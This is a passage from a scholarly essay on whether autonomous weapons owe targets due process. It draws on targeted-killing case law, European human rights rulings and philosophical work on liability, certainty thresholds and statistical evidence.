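Soldiers in combat seldom know whom they are killing. But a government sometimes chooses a person by name and has weeks or months to decide, so lack of time is a poor excuse for omitting procedure. Most of what courts and officials have said about the process due to a target concerns these cases.

In the early 2000s, Israel killed a number of Palestinians whom it accused of organising attacks. A human rights group asked the country's Supreme Court to stop the practice. The government argued that the targets were "unlawful combatants" whom it could attack at any time. As the International Commission of Jurists reported, the court rejected that argument in December 2006, but it also refused to ban targeted killing altogether. It held that the suspects remained civilians, and that the army could target them only while they were taking a direct part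 in hostilities. It set four conditions:

1. The army must have strong and convincing information about the person's identity and activities.
2. It must arrest the person instead, if it can do so without too much danger to its soldiers or to civilians.
3. The expected harm to bystanders must not be excessive.
4. An independent investigation must follow, and in suitable cases the state should compensate innocent civilians whom the attack harmed.

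*Public Committee Against Torture v. Government* (Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch, 2006) also requires the military to examine each case on its merits beforehand, and allows courts to scrutinise the findings. This is much closer to due process than anything in Article 57, because it includes an individual decision, a demanding standard of evidence and a later review by somebody other than the attackers. The suspect still has no hearing before he dies.

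The court could impose the four conditions because it classified the suspects as civilians. A uniformed member of an enemy army may be attacked even while asleep, and the conditions would not require anyone to arrest him instead. They protect the fighter on the road only if he has joined the fighting without belonging to an armed force. The judges plainly assumed that officers would assess the evidence and that people would investigate. Critics of autonomous weapons can cite the ruling as a model of human judgement, while defenders can reply that the judges were comparing more careful officials with less careful ones and were not considering machines.

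In American law, the question arose through detention. The government held Yaser Hamdi, a US citizen captured in Afghanistan, without trial as an enemy fighter. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the leading opinion in the Supreme Court applied the balancing test from the 1976 disability case. According to Opinio Juris' *OLC Memo* (2014), Hamdi was entitled to know why the government was holding him and to be heard by a neutral decision-maker once the battlefield emergency had passed. Under the opinion, soldiers owe none of this at the moment of capture. If they need not hold a hearing before seizing someone, it is hard to see why they would have to hold one before shooting him in the same firefight.

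The government then used the same test to justify killing a citizen far from any firefight. Anwar al-Aulaqi was an American-born cleric in Yemen whom officials accused of helping to plan attacks for al-Qaeda. In February 2010 the Office of Legal Counsel (2010), which advises the executive branch on the law, accepted that the constitutional right to due process probably applied to him even there. The U.S. Department of Justice's longer memorandum, *Applicability of Federal Criminal Laws and the Constitution to Contemplated Lethal Operations* (2010), followed in July. A drone strike killed him in September 2011, and a court released the memorandum, with parts blacked out, in 2014.

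Common Dreams' *US Forced to Release Memo on Extrajudicial Drone Killing of US Citizen* (2014) quotes the conditions the memorandum relied on. Al-Aulaqi had to pose a "continued and imminent" threat to Americans, the highest intelligence officers had to have reviewed the facts, and capture had to be infeasible. The lawyers weighed his interest in staying alive against the government's interest in protecting other people and concluded that the Constitution did not forbid the strike.

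Opinio Juris objects that the memorandum quoted the balancing test without one of its three factors: the risk of error and how much further safeguards would reduce it. This is a serious omission. Nobody doubted that al-Aulaqi had a great deal to lose or that the government had an interest in preventing attacks, but another safeguard could have checked whether the secret evidence against him was right.

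Attorney General Eric Holder defended the policy in a March 2012 speech, saying that the Constitution "guarantees due process, not judicial process". He meant that a careful review inside the executive branch could be enough. Holder was right that due process does not always require a court, or even a hearing before the government acts. But the man in the disability case could have a hearing later and recover his payments, whereas al-Aulaqi could not. The officials who reviewed the evidence also belonged to the government that accused him and wanted him dead, which was a much greater conflict of interest than Lord Cottenham's canal shares.

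Al-Aulaqi had something like notice, because newspapers reported that he was on a target list. His father sued to have him removed, but a federal judge dismissed the case in December 2010 and said that al-Aulaqi could come forward peacefully and go to court himself. The fighter on the road has no comparable option, because nobody has told him that a machine is targeting men like him.

In all these cases, people chose a named target in advance. The chair of the Geneva talks distinguishes finding a target from choosing one, and by that distinction a machine that searched a city for al-Aulaqi's face would only have found him. The cases therefore give little guidance on who may choose an unnamed target, whether the choice is made by a machine or by officials ordering "signature strikes", which target unidentified people whose behaviour fits a pattern.

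### What human rights law adds

Human rights treaties start from the rights of the person killed. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the state must justify a death, and the court in Strasbourg examines much more than the final shot.

In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state can violate the right to life by planning an operation badly, even if the soldiers who fire are not at fault. In March 1988 British soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. The soldiers believed that the three had parked a car bomb and could set it off with a hidden remote control, but there was no bomb in the car and none of the three had a detonator. The court accepted that the soldiers had good reason for their belief and did not blame them for acting on it. By ten votes to nine, it still found a violation, because the authorities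 had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border, and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. They had also given that intelligence as fact to soldiers trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead.

The court held that the state had wronged the three through the way it planned and controlled the operation, but it refused to award damages to the families because the three had been planning a bombing. This is about as close as a court has come to endorsing the procedural objection. Procedure was not the only fault in the killings, however, because the three posed no immediate threat and the authorities could have arrested them.

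The duty to plan and control an operation properly can also count for or against autonomous weapons. It lets a court examine the officer who activated the machine, the people who tested it and the description they gave it. But if the state's duty is to plan carefully, the case sets no general rule that a person must decide again just before each shot.

The European Court has also applied the duty to investigate killings to an airstrike. In September 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an airstrike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz. The strike killed many people, including two young sons of Abdul Hanan. German prosecutors closed their investigation of the colonel after finding that he had checked repeatedly with an informant and had believed only insurgents were at the site. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the court held that Germany had a duty to investigate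 the deaths and had fulfilled it.

This duty to investigate gives the dead man's family an explanation, but it does not give him any part in the decision to kill him. The prosecutors in the Kunduz case relied heavily on what one person had believed and why. After an autonomous attack, prosecutors could question the officer about activating the weapon, but they would have only the machine's records of how it selected the target. Those records might be clearer than a soldier's memory.

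In General Comment 36 (2019), which Human Rights Watch cites on arbitrary killing, the United Nations Human Rights Committee says that killing in accordance with the law of war is generally not arbitrary. It also says that states should disclose their criteria for attacks, including how they identify targets and whether they considered less harmful means. The committee concludes that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgement" unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life.

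Opponents of the weapons can read this as close to a ban, because a machine without compassion or judgement might never meet the condition. Others can reply that the word "unless" would have no purpose if every such weapon failed automatically. The second reading fits the wording better, though the committee clearly put the burden of proof on states that want the weapons. Its comments are influential interpretations of the treaty, but they do not bind states as the treaty does.

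### The European Court and active fighting

For several years, European human rights law seemed not to apply to the heaviest fighting. The Convention protects only people within a state's "jurisdiction". In a 2021 judgment about the five-day war between Georgia and Russia in 2008, the court held that victims of the fighting were outside Russia's jurisdiction because of the "context of chaos". Critics widely attacked the ruling for leaving battlefield conduct outside human rights law, according to Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog about the court.

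In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights took a different view of Russia's attacks on Ukraine. *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) describes the attacks between 2014 and 2022 as extensive, strategically planned and "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". The court held that by carrying them out to take control of territory, Russia had assumed a degree of responsibility for the people they affected, which brought those people within its jurisdiction even in places it did not control. The court also said that the law of war never completely excludes the Convention, although judges use that law to interpret what the Convention requires.

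The same judgment deals with the missile that shot down a Malaysian airliner, flight MH17, over eastern Ukraine in 2014 and killed all 298 people on board. According to the Dutch government, the launcher was operating without the rest of its system, so it could recognise only its own side's military aircraft and classed everything else as a foe. The court found that the launch violated the right to life, and that Russia committed further violations by failing to reduce the danger to civilian aircraft and failing to investigate.

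The court has clearly extended its reach, but nobody yet knows how far. Its reasoning depends on a long campaign to seize territory, and the judges did not overrule the 2001 decision that had put a single NATO airstrike in Yugoslavia outside the Convention. A planned deployment of autonomous weapons would be hard to describe as chaos, so states that rely on them may find it harder to escape the court's scrutiny. Even so, the violations the court found in Russia's military operations concerned attacks that broke the law of war, and killings of civilians and of soldiers who could no longer fight. The court did not hold that Russia wronged armed Ukrainian soldiers by attacking them lawfully, nor did it say that a human must choose each target.

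### How the police must justify a killing

Outside combat, the standard is much stricter. The Convention permits lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary for one of a few purposes, such as defending someone from unlawful violence. A police officer who sees an armed gangster walking down the road may not shoot him for being a gangster. The officer needs a reason based on what the man is doing now, and must try to arrest him if possible. Under United Nations principles adopted in 1990, police should identify themselves before firing and give a clear warning, with time for the person to respond, unless that would be too dangerous or plainly pointless.

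The gangster therefore gets an individualised decision and usually a chance to answer, while a soldier owes an enemy fighter neither. Brehm accepts some targeting by category under the law of war, but argues that human rights law requires officials to justify force against each individual. She concludes that human rights law leaves extremely little room for autonomous weapons, and that outside combat a human must be personally engaged in every use of force.

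The demand for an individual justification is well established, but the demand for a human is Brehm's inference from it. The European Court considered a related question in 2001, in a case about former East German leaders whom German courts had convicted over deaths at the border. East Germany had lined the border with mines and devices that fired automatically at people trying to leave. The court said that these weapons, because of their "automatic and indiscriminate effect", flagrantly infringed fundamental rights that East Germany's own constitution recognised. In the same sentence of its judgment, it condemned the orders that told border guards to "annihilate" anyone who crossed. The guards were human, but their orders required them to treat every fugitive alike, as the devices did.

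Brehm's case for human control is stronger where it is unclear which rules apply. She argues that people must keep enough control to work out in time which law governs an attack and to adapt if the answer changes. The armed man on the road may be a smuggler with no part in the war, or a ceasefire may have begun an hour after the officer activated the machine. In either case, killing him requires a reason specific to him, and a machine that only matches men to a description of enemy fighters cannot provide one.

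## Is choosing a target enough like judging a defendant?

The law of war gives the fighter on the road some of a defendant's protections but not a hearing. Whether that wrongs him depends on why courts owe defendants a hearing and whether those reasons apply to him.

| | Judging a defendant | Choosing a target |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To punish a crime | To defend against an enemy |
| Ground | What the defendant did | What the target is now, or the threat he now poses |
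| Decider | A judge or jury with no stake in the result | The target's enemy |
| Time | Weeks or months | Often seconds, but months for some named targets |
| Chance to answer | A hearing, usually with a lawyer | Surrender, if he knows he is under attack |
| Correction | Appeal, release, compensation | Calling off the strike before it lands |

The differences in purpose and ground matter morally, because they change what the decider needs to know. The rest are mostly practical.

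### Punishment and defence

A court that punishes Ana, the cashier, must think she deserves it, but the soldier watching the road need not think the fighter deserves to be killed. The fighter may be a decent man whose government forced him to enlist. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2011), in *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War*, denies that an attacker's desert is part of the justification for harming him in self-defence. If he is right, much of a trial has no counterpart in combat, because courts hear evidence about intentions, excuses and mitigating circumstances to judge what a defendant deserves.

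Governments sometimes describe targeted killing as if it were punishment. When Barack Obama announced the killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011, he said that "justice has been done". McMahan points out in *Targeted Killing* that this implies the killing was a punishment. If it was, the lack of a trial was a serious fault, because a state must prove people's individual guilt in court before punishing them (Blum and Heymann 2010).

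The difference in purpose doesn't remove every reason for a hearing. When a state confines a mentally ill man because he is likely to hurt somebody, it is protecting other people, not punishing him. Most legal systems still let him contest the decision, because he may have something to say about whether he is dangerous. So a defensive purpose removes the need to prove guilt, but not necessarily the need to hear the person.

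*Targeted Warfare* (Issacharoff and Pildes 2013) observes that criminal courts judge a completed act, while military decisions estimate future danger. Past conduct may be the best evidence of that danger, but it does not settle whether someone may be attacked. A sniper who killed five people this morning may not be attacked once he surrenders, but a recruit who has never fired a shot may be. Ana could still be convicted of her theft after surrendering, because the court would be judging what she had already done.

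A trial establishes what a defendant did, which will not change, so the court can take its time. Whether a man is still fighting can change in a second, so a recent observation protects him better than a thorough file. This is awkward for critics of autonomous weapons, because a machine that observes the man as it fires may protect him better than an officer who studied him the day before, provided that the machine can recognise a surrender.

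### Differences that depend on circumstances

A soldier choosing a target is a judge in his own cause, which would disqualify him in any court. We accept this in war, as we do in self-defence, because nobody neutral is available to decide. If neutral observers could rule instantly and reliably on whether each target was a fighter who had not surrendered, an army would have no good excuse for ignoring them. An autonomous weapon feels no fear or hatred, but it would not be neutral either, because it applies a description that the target's enemies wrote.

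Lack of time is also a practical obstacle, but governments seldom face it when they plan to kill a named person. An execution is as final as a killing in war, so the finality of death does not separate war from criminal justice either. That finality is a reason to take more care beforehand in both.

The chance to answer is harder to classify. Warning the fighter would usually lose the soldiers the advantage of surprise and might get them killed, but these are practical obstacles. Without them, he might say that he is a farmer, or that he surrenders. He might also say that the soldiers have invaded his country and that he has every right to carry a rifle on his own road. Under the law of war, this last answer makes no difference, because fighters on both sides are equally open to attack. If the law is morally right about this, he has much less to say than Ana, who could at least argue about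 her unpaid wages, but if it is wrong, he may have a complete defence that nobody will hear. Philosophers disagree about whether the law is right, and so they hold very different views about the procedure that attackers owe him.

### The view that soldiers owe an enemy no process

The political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known defence of the legal position in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argues that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill, even if one side was wrong to start the war. A man who takes up arms makes himself dangerous and loses his immunity from attack. He remains a legitimate target even while he bathes, though Walzer recognises that soldiers often hold their fire in such cases. On this view, the soldier on the road needs to know only that the man is an enemy fighter who has not surrendered.

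Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has written a history of autonomous weapons, calls the complaint that human dignity requires a human to make the decision to kill "almost bizarre". He argues that no legal, ethical or historical tradition gives soldiers a right to a dignified death at the hands of their enemies. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who made a related point to the Geneva expert group in 2015, notes in Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* that we do not require soldiers to consider the gravity of killing each time they pull a trigger. He adds that nobody expects a guided missile to be respectful. Lin leaves open whether the people who design and deploy a weapon should consider the gravity of killing instead.

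Scharre is right about the tradition, but the procedural objection does not depend on dying well. Anthony Pfaff, a retired colonel who teaches ethics at the US Army War College, answers him in *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge. Pfaff writes that the concern is whether people's reasons for harming somebody take account of the victim as a person. His example is a machine judge, which might consider more data than a human but could not ask whether it would have done the same in the defendant's place. Pfaff thinks that using such a judge would be wrong even if its judgement were correct, and that letting a machine decide who dies seems worse.

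Pfaff then limits his comparison. He says a state may have to secure justice for its citizens but not for foreigners, though it must still avoid treating foreigners unjustly. He ends by arguing that if the weapons are more precise than soldiers and never act out of rage or fatigue, they put nobody at greater risk, so using them can count as acting for the sake of the people they might harm. This is a good argument for villagers, but it fails for the fighter, because a more precise weapon is more likely to kill him. Pfaff would need another reason to say that the machine respects the fighter, or he would have to agree with Scharre that the fighter is owed no such respect.

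An argument from tradition has limited force against a proposal to change that tradition. Armies once routinely killed prisoners, and a defender of the practice could have said that no tradition gave defeated enemies a right to live.

The more serious gap in this view concerns the man's status. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2015), two philosophers who defend autonomous weapons adopt the ordinary legal distinction between fighters and civilians for the sake of argument. On that assumption, they write, combatants "have no complaint against being killed", but non-combatants do. But the soldier on the road sees only a man with something long over his shoulder, who could be either. From Walzer's equality, the soldier can work out what he may do to a fighter, but not how sure he must be that the man is one.

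### The view that attackers have a duty to find out

In *Targeted Killing in Morality and Law*, McMahan (2022) rejects Walzer's view that soldiers on both sides are moral equals. He argues that in basic morality just war is a form of police action, governed by the same principles. A police officer may shoot a gunman who is threatening a crowd, but the danger she poses to him does not give him a right to shoot her. Similarly, McMahan thinks that soldiers who fight only to repel an unjust invasion do nothing to lose their right to life, so killing them wrongs them gravely even if the invaders follow every rule of the law of war.

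If so, attackers have much more to find out. Before firing, the soldier on the road would need good reason to think that his own side's cause was just, and perhaps that this man bore some responsibility for the threat he posed. Walzer replied that McMahan had described what responsibility in war would be like if war were a peacetime activity. McMahan accepts part of this point in *Killing in war*, where he allows that the rules of war have to accommodate the limits of what people can know, so they cannot simply restate the principles of individual morality.

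*The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (Lazar, 2010) describes a problem with basing liability to be killed on responsibility. Many soldiers on the unjust side are frightened conscripts, believe their government's lies or contribute almost nothing to the fighting. If liability requires a lot of responsibility, many of them are not liable, and even an army with a just cause could hardly fight without wronging people. If it requires very little, taxpayers and voters may be liable too, and civilians lose their protection.

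McMahan's theory gives us a reason to worry about killing in general, but not a reason to prefer the soldier's missile to the machine. In the two killings on the road, neither the soldier nor the machine can detect whether the fighter is a deceived conscript, so if failing to establish this wrongs him, both killings wrong him. The officer can consider whether the war is just before activating the machine, as the soldier can before going to the road.

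### How sure must an attacker be?

The legal philosopher Adil Ahmad Haque defends a duty to find out, one that soldiers could follow in practice because it keeps the ordinary distinction between fighters and civilians. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), he criticises the common view that how certain an attacker must be depends only on balancing military and humanitarian considerations. He argues that this view would let soldiers deliberately kill people who were probably civilians if enough were at stake militarily.

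Haque proposes that an attacker must always reasonably believe that the target is a combatant, however great the military advantage of a strike. How much more certainty is required depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and on the principle that killing somebody is worse than failing to prevent a death. Planned strikes on people who pose no immediate threat almost always require "conclusive reason" to believe that they are combatants. Soldiers must also accept whatever risk is necessary to become sure enough, and if they cannot or will not, they must hold their fire.

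In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, Haque applies this to an airstrike in Mosul. In September 2015 the coalition fighting Islamic State destroyed the homes of the Razzo family. Basim Razzo survived, but the strike killed his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. Analysts had watched the houses by drone for a total of 95 minutes over three days. They saw no women or children. They saw unarmed men opening a gate for cars and interpreted this as guards controlling access to a military site.

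Haque objects that men open gates at family homes too. If an observation is equally likely at a military or a civilian house, it should not make anyone more confident that the house is military. The analysts needed to look for something they would be unlikely to see at a civilian home. As far as the partly censored report shows, nothing prevented them from watching for longer. The coalition's own inquiry nonetheless called the targeting process sound. People made all these judgements, yet the family did not get the kind of attention that the warrant judge is supposed to give an absent suspect.

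Governments require different levels of certainty. The Netherlands tells its forces to treat someone as a civilian if there is any uncertainty. France and Britain require this only if substantial doubt remains, and not at the expense of a commander's duty to protect the troops. Haque would require at least a reasonable belief based on a "clear preponderance" of reliable evidence. Kimberly Ferzan, a legal theorist, replies in *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) that the test should be the preponderance of the evidence itself, partly because a test about beliefs creates conceptual and practical problems. The difference matters for autonomous weapons because a machine that matches shapes to a description probably doesn't believe anything. Under Haque's test we would therefore have to ask what the officer reasonably believed about the machine, while under Ferzan's we could ask directly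 whether the evidence was good enough.

### What a second check is worth

A calculation shows how a duty to find out works. Suppose the soldier thinks there is a 90% chance that the man on the road is a fighter. Letting a fighter go counts as a harm of 1, killing a civilian as a harm of 20, and a correct decision as 0.

The expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 if the soldier fires and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if he holds fire. He should therefore hold fire, even though the man is very probably a fighter. If *p* is the probability that the man is a fighter, firing is better only when 20 × (1 − *p*) is less than *p*, so *p* must be above 20/21, or about 95.2%.

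Now suppose he can make a second check, perhaps with a better camera, that is right 95% of the time for both fighters and civilians. Suppose he uses it on a thousand such men, of whom 900 are fighters.

| | Check indicates a fighter | Check indicates a civilian |
|---|---|---|
| 900 fighters | 855 | 45 |
| 100 civilians | 5 | 95 |

If the check indicates a fighter, the chance that the man is one rises to 855/860, or 99.4%, and the soldier may fire. If it indicates a civilian, the chance falls to 45/140, or 32%, and the soldier should not fire. Among a thousand men, following the check kills five civilians, a loss of 100, and lets 45 fighters go, a loss of 45. The total loss is 145, or 0.145 per man, compared with 0.9 per man for holding fire every time. Waiting for the result does no harm in this example, because without the check the soldier would have had to let the man pass.

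The check helps only if it can change what the soldier does. If he were more than about 99.74% sure, even a result indicating a civilian would leave him above the 95.2% threshold, so he would fire anyway. If he were completely certain, the check would be useless, and obeying it would do harm by letting one fighter in twenty go. A duty to check based on these numbers would therefore disappear if a machine were perfectly accurate. The result would also be the same for a human who checks and a machine that is right equally often.

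Haque would not accept the calculation as a complete account. Suppose the man may be about to blow up a crowded checkpoint, so that letting a fighter go counts as a harm of 30 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to 20/50, and the calculation would let the soldier fire at someone with a 60% chance of being a civilian. Haque's minimum forbids this. It gives each person a protection that the danger to others cannot outweigh, much as courts will not convict a probably innocent defendant to deter a crime wave. Targeting does resemble judging here, but the similarity concerns how strong the evidence must be, and a machine could be programmed to observe the same minimum.

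Simpson and Müller treat the duty to find out as a matter of engineering standards. Engineers build a bridge to withstand foreseeable floods, and if a flood that comes once in 300 years destroys it, perhaps nobody is to blame. In the same way, they think it could be permissible to use robots that attacked one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. The risk to civilians would have to be lower than it would be from an all-human army, and as low as the technology allows. Regulators could test for this before a war, without anyone having to examine the individual man on the road.

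That approach is attractive if the only question is how much danger an army may impose on villagers. It offers less protection to an individual villager whose status is doubtful. If a weapon with an excellent overall record attacked anyone with a 60% chance of being a fighter, Haque could still object that it should have spared a particular person it attacked. A satisfactory standard would have to limit the total number of mistakes and also set a minimum level of evidence for each attack.

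All these standards, like the legal duty to verify, mainly benefit civilians. They benefit an armed fighter only when attackers lack the evidence to identify him. He then has the same complaint Ana would have if officials jailed her on a hunch.

### When killing becomes individual

Issacharoff and Pildes think the procedure that attackers owe depends on the kind of killing. In a traditional war, a uniform made someone a target. A clerk was as open to attack as a gunner, and attackers bombed barracks without asking what each man inside had done. Members of groups such as al-Qaeda wear no uniform and seldom join formally, so a government often identifies them by their acts. It has to decide whether a man planned a bombing, rather than whether he belongs to an enemy army. When it kills him on the basis of that decision, Issacharoff and Pildes say, the killing begins to look like an "implicit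 adjudication of individual responsibility".

They describe how the American government developed procedures to match. In the Obama administration, more than a hundred officials met by video every week or so to discuss suspects' biographies, and approving a name could take five or six sessions. Officials removed names if the suspects no longer seemed to pose an imminent threat. In Afghanistan, a senior commander, the defence secretary or the president had to approve any planned military strike expected to cause even one civilian casualty.

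It is hard to know how well such procedures worked. Issacharoff and Pildes cite the law professor Gregory McNeal, who reported that fewer than 1% of the strikes that followed the military's protocol for limiting civilian casualties had caused any. They caution that others had yet to test his findings, which did not cover the CIA. Later evidence from another campaign gives reason to doubt official figures. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than a hundred coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017 and found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged.

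Issacharoff and Pildes do not want courts to take over targeting decisions. A judge who approved killings in secret, after hearing only the government, might remind people of the Star Chamber, an English court that became known for arbitrary justice. They also insist that the purpose of targeting remains defensive even when the evidence concerns past acts. McMahan goes somewhat further, saying that if we had to choose between the norms of police action and those of war for fighting terrorism, we should choose the former.

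This view explains why a strike on al-Aulaqi seems to call for more procedure than shelling a trench. But naming a target cannot by itself create that need. In April 1943, American codebreakers read the itinerary of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, and pilots shot down his plane. The Americans chose him by name and had days to prepare. Few people would say they owed him a hearing, because nobody doubted that he commanded an enemy fleet. Al-Aulaqi's case is different because the government relied on a disputed claim about what he had done and was planning, and he might have been able to answer it.

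A strike on a named person therefore resembles a verdict when the reason for it is an accusation. If attackers need more procedure in such cases only because accusations are easy to get wrong, better evidence could replace the procedure. But if the accused person is also entitled to have his own account considered, as Waldron's view of hearings implies, he should have a chance to answer however accurate the evidence is. The weekly meetings did not give him that chance, although every official at them was human.

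This argument does little for the fighter on the road, because the officer's description covers a class of enemy fighters and nobody has accused this man of anything in particular. The argument applies best to planned strikes on named suspects, where people usually make the choice already. But better technology could change that. Issacharoff and Pildes suggest that an army that becomes able to discriminate more finely may become obliged to do so. If a machine could reliably tell a fighter on his way to an attack from an army cook going home on leave, it would be harder to defend killing both on the grounds that they wear the same uniform. The machine would then strengthen the case for individualised decisions, and it might be better than the soldier at making them.

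### Lessons for courts from weapons

If judging and targeting are alike in the relevant ways, arguments about one should apply to the other. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Automated Weaponry and Artificial Intelligence*, the Australian judge Melissa Perry calls automated weapons a "prism" for examining the limits of computerised decisions, including decisions about welfare benefits. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) develop the idea in detail in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, drawing lessons for courts from autonomous weapons and surgical robots.

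They give human control three functions: a person can catch the machine's mistakes, be held responsible for the result, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives and freedom. How much control is necessary depends on the machine's task, where it performs that task and how it works. They distinguish four ways of dividing the work in a court.

| Who decides | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
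|---|---|
| A judge, with a program's support | Anywhere, if judges have proper training and can understand the program |
| A judge approves or rejects a program's recommendation and must justify departing from it | Routine tasks, and at most this much automation where liberty or family life is at stake |
| A program issues a binding decision, and a human reviews it if a party asks | Routine tasks, but not decisions about fundamental rights |
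| A program's decision is final | Only rights that people may give up, with everyone's informed consent |

For weapons, they normally require a human to select the target, or at least to choose among several that a program suggests, rather than just approve a single suggestion. They would allow exceptions, such as defences against incoming missiles. This is stricter than their rule for prison sentences, where a judge may approve a single recommendation, and it is the reverse of the view that combat carries no procedural demands. The stricter rule makes sense if the main concern is catching mistakes, because someone killed by mistake can't appeal as a prisoner can.

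The first two functions carry over well, because armies and courts both make mistakes that somebody should try to catch and somebody must answer for. These functions are reasons for human control as long as people perform them better than the alternatives. But Amoroso and Tamburrini do not derive the demand for a moral agent from the comparison. They base it on human dignity for weapons, and for courts largely on European data protection law, whose drafters also worried about treating people as mere objects. Both arguments assume that only a person should make such decisions. Finding the same assumption in both does not show that it is true, so the comparison does not give Asaro's third premise the support it lacked.

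Amoroso and Tamburrini also give a reason for human judges that does not apply to war. A program that learns from old cases may apply their rules consistently but fail to revise them as society's moral views change, so the law would stagnate. In 2021 they expected machines to be unable to make such revisions for a long time. Language models can now argue for overturning a precedent, but people may still reasonably want human judges to decide when the law should change. Unlike a court's ruling, which can change the law for later cases, the soldier's decision to fire at the man on the road does not change the rules.

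## Is it wrong to kill someone because he fits a profile, even if the profile is right?

A targeting profile marks a man as a target because of features he shares with other people. Even if the profile is accurate, this can seem unfair, much as it seems unfair to convict someone on statistics alone.

Suppose 25 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 24 of them join in killing a guard and the other hides behind a shed. Footage from a distant camera shows how many men took part but not their faces, and no witness can tell the men apart. Prosecutors pick one prisoner at random and charge him with murder. The chance that he is guilty is 96%, yet many people would refuse to convict him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces such puzzles to several writers, including the legal scholar Charles Nesson.

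The problem is that the same evidence counts equally against all 25 men, so a court that accepted it could convict every one of them while knowing that one was innocent. The 96% figure itself is high enough. *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), cites a survey in which over two thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95% or less.

Suppose attackers know that a walled compound holds 24 fighters and one civilian, all dressed alike. They set a machine to attack the next man who comes out, and it kills him. The chance that he was a fighter is again 96%, just above the 95.2% threshold for the soldier on the road, so by that calculation the machine should fire.

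In a comparison case, a camera watches a road with 25 fighters and 25 civilians on it and classifies people in each group correctly 96% of the time. On average, it marks 24 fighters and one civilian as targets, so each man it marks has a 96% chance of being a fighter, the same as the man from the compound. If killing the man from the compound still seems worse, the reason must be the kind of evidence, not its strength.

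### Was the attacker right only by luck?

Thomson describes two men, Tice and Simonson, who independently fire shotguns at a third. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson five. A single pellet kills the victim, and nobody can tell whose it was. Tice is 95% likely to be the killer, but Thomson doubts that a court may convict him of murder on that basis.

She thinks people want evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in question, which such cases lack. Her other example is a taxi that causes a crash at night in a town where six cabs in ten are red. That proportion would be the same whichever cab was to blame. A witness's report of a red cab does have a causal connection, because the cab's colour would explain what the witness saw. Evidence can also concern a cause of the crash. If the red cab company had given its drivers a party that evening and it became a drunken brawl, the party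 would help explain why one of them crashed.

Thomson accepts that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics. In her view, causally connected evidence matters because it stops a correct verdict from being mere luck. A jury that convicts on the toss of a coin acts unjustly even if the defendant is guilty and deserves the penalty. She is quite sympathetic to the view that a jury that convicted Tice on the pellets alone would also act unjustly.

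This is very close to the procedural objection, since it gives a guilty man a complaint about a correct result. A fighter who left the compound could likewise say that the attackers were right about him only by luck. But Thomson bases her account on what jurors do when they declare someone guilty and so cause other officials to punish him, and attackers make no such declaration.

She also holds that the worse a mistake would be compared with a failure to act, the surer one must be that the evidence guarantees the conclusion. In a criminal court, punishing an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one. In war, the fighter who leaves the compound may kill several people within the hour, so the difference between killing the wrong person and failing to act can be smaller. Her account therefore supports caution about statistical targeting without ruling it out.

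### Would they have killed him anyway?

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, offer a different explanation. They call a belief *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone who believes her lottery ticket has lost because the odds were a million to one would believe the same if it had won, so her belief is not sensitive. It would be sensitive if she had checked the numbers in a newspaper, because she would probably have noticed a win, even though newspapers sometimes misprint results.

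The belief that the man from the compound is a fighter is not sensitive. Had he been the civilian, the head count would have been the same and the machine would still have killed him. On the road, the camera would probably have spared him. (The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a related test called safety, which asks roughly whether the belief could easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend their own account against him.)

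Enoch and colleagues explain the reluctance but deny that it should guide the law by itself. They ask which of two criminal justice systems a parent would choose for her children. One convicts only on sensitive evidence, while the other ignores sensitivity but convicts fewer innocent people. They think she should choose the second, more accurate system, and that preferring the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge. A villager choosing between two armies could reason the same way. If the army that relied on crude statistics really killed fewer civilians, it would be hard to tell her to prefer the other.

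They do find a practical reason for courts to distrust statistics. Suppose 98% of the people in a stadium got in without paying, and courts will convict anyone there on that figure alone. John is outside deciding whether to buy a ticket. If he goes in, a court will convict him whether or not he pays. The threat of punishment therefore gives him no reason to buy a ticket, since it can deter him only if his own choice affects whether he is punished.

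The same is true in war. If an army attacks every man of fighting age in a valley, a man there is no safer if he stays out of the fighting or quits and goes home. That is a good reason for armies to avoid broad profiles, but it concerns how other people will behave, so it does not show that the army wronged a fighter it killed.

The civilian in the compound can make the simpler complaint that nothing about him could have saved him. The fighter can complain only that the attackers would have killed him even if he had been that civilian. This is a fair criticism of the attackers, and it resembles the complaint Ana could make if officials had jailed her on a hunch. But better evidence would answer it, whether collected by a human or a machine.

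### Which machine evidence passes?

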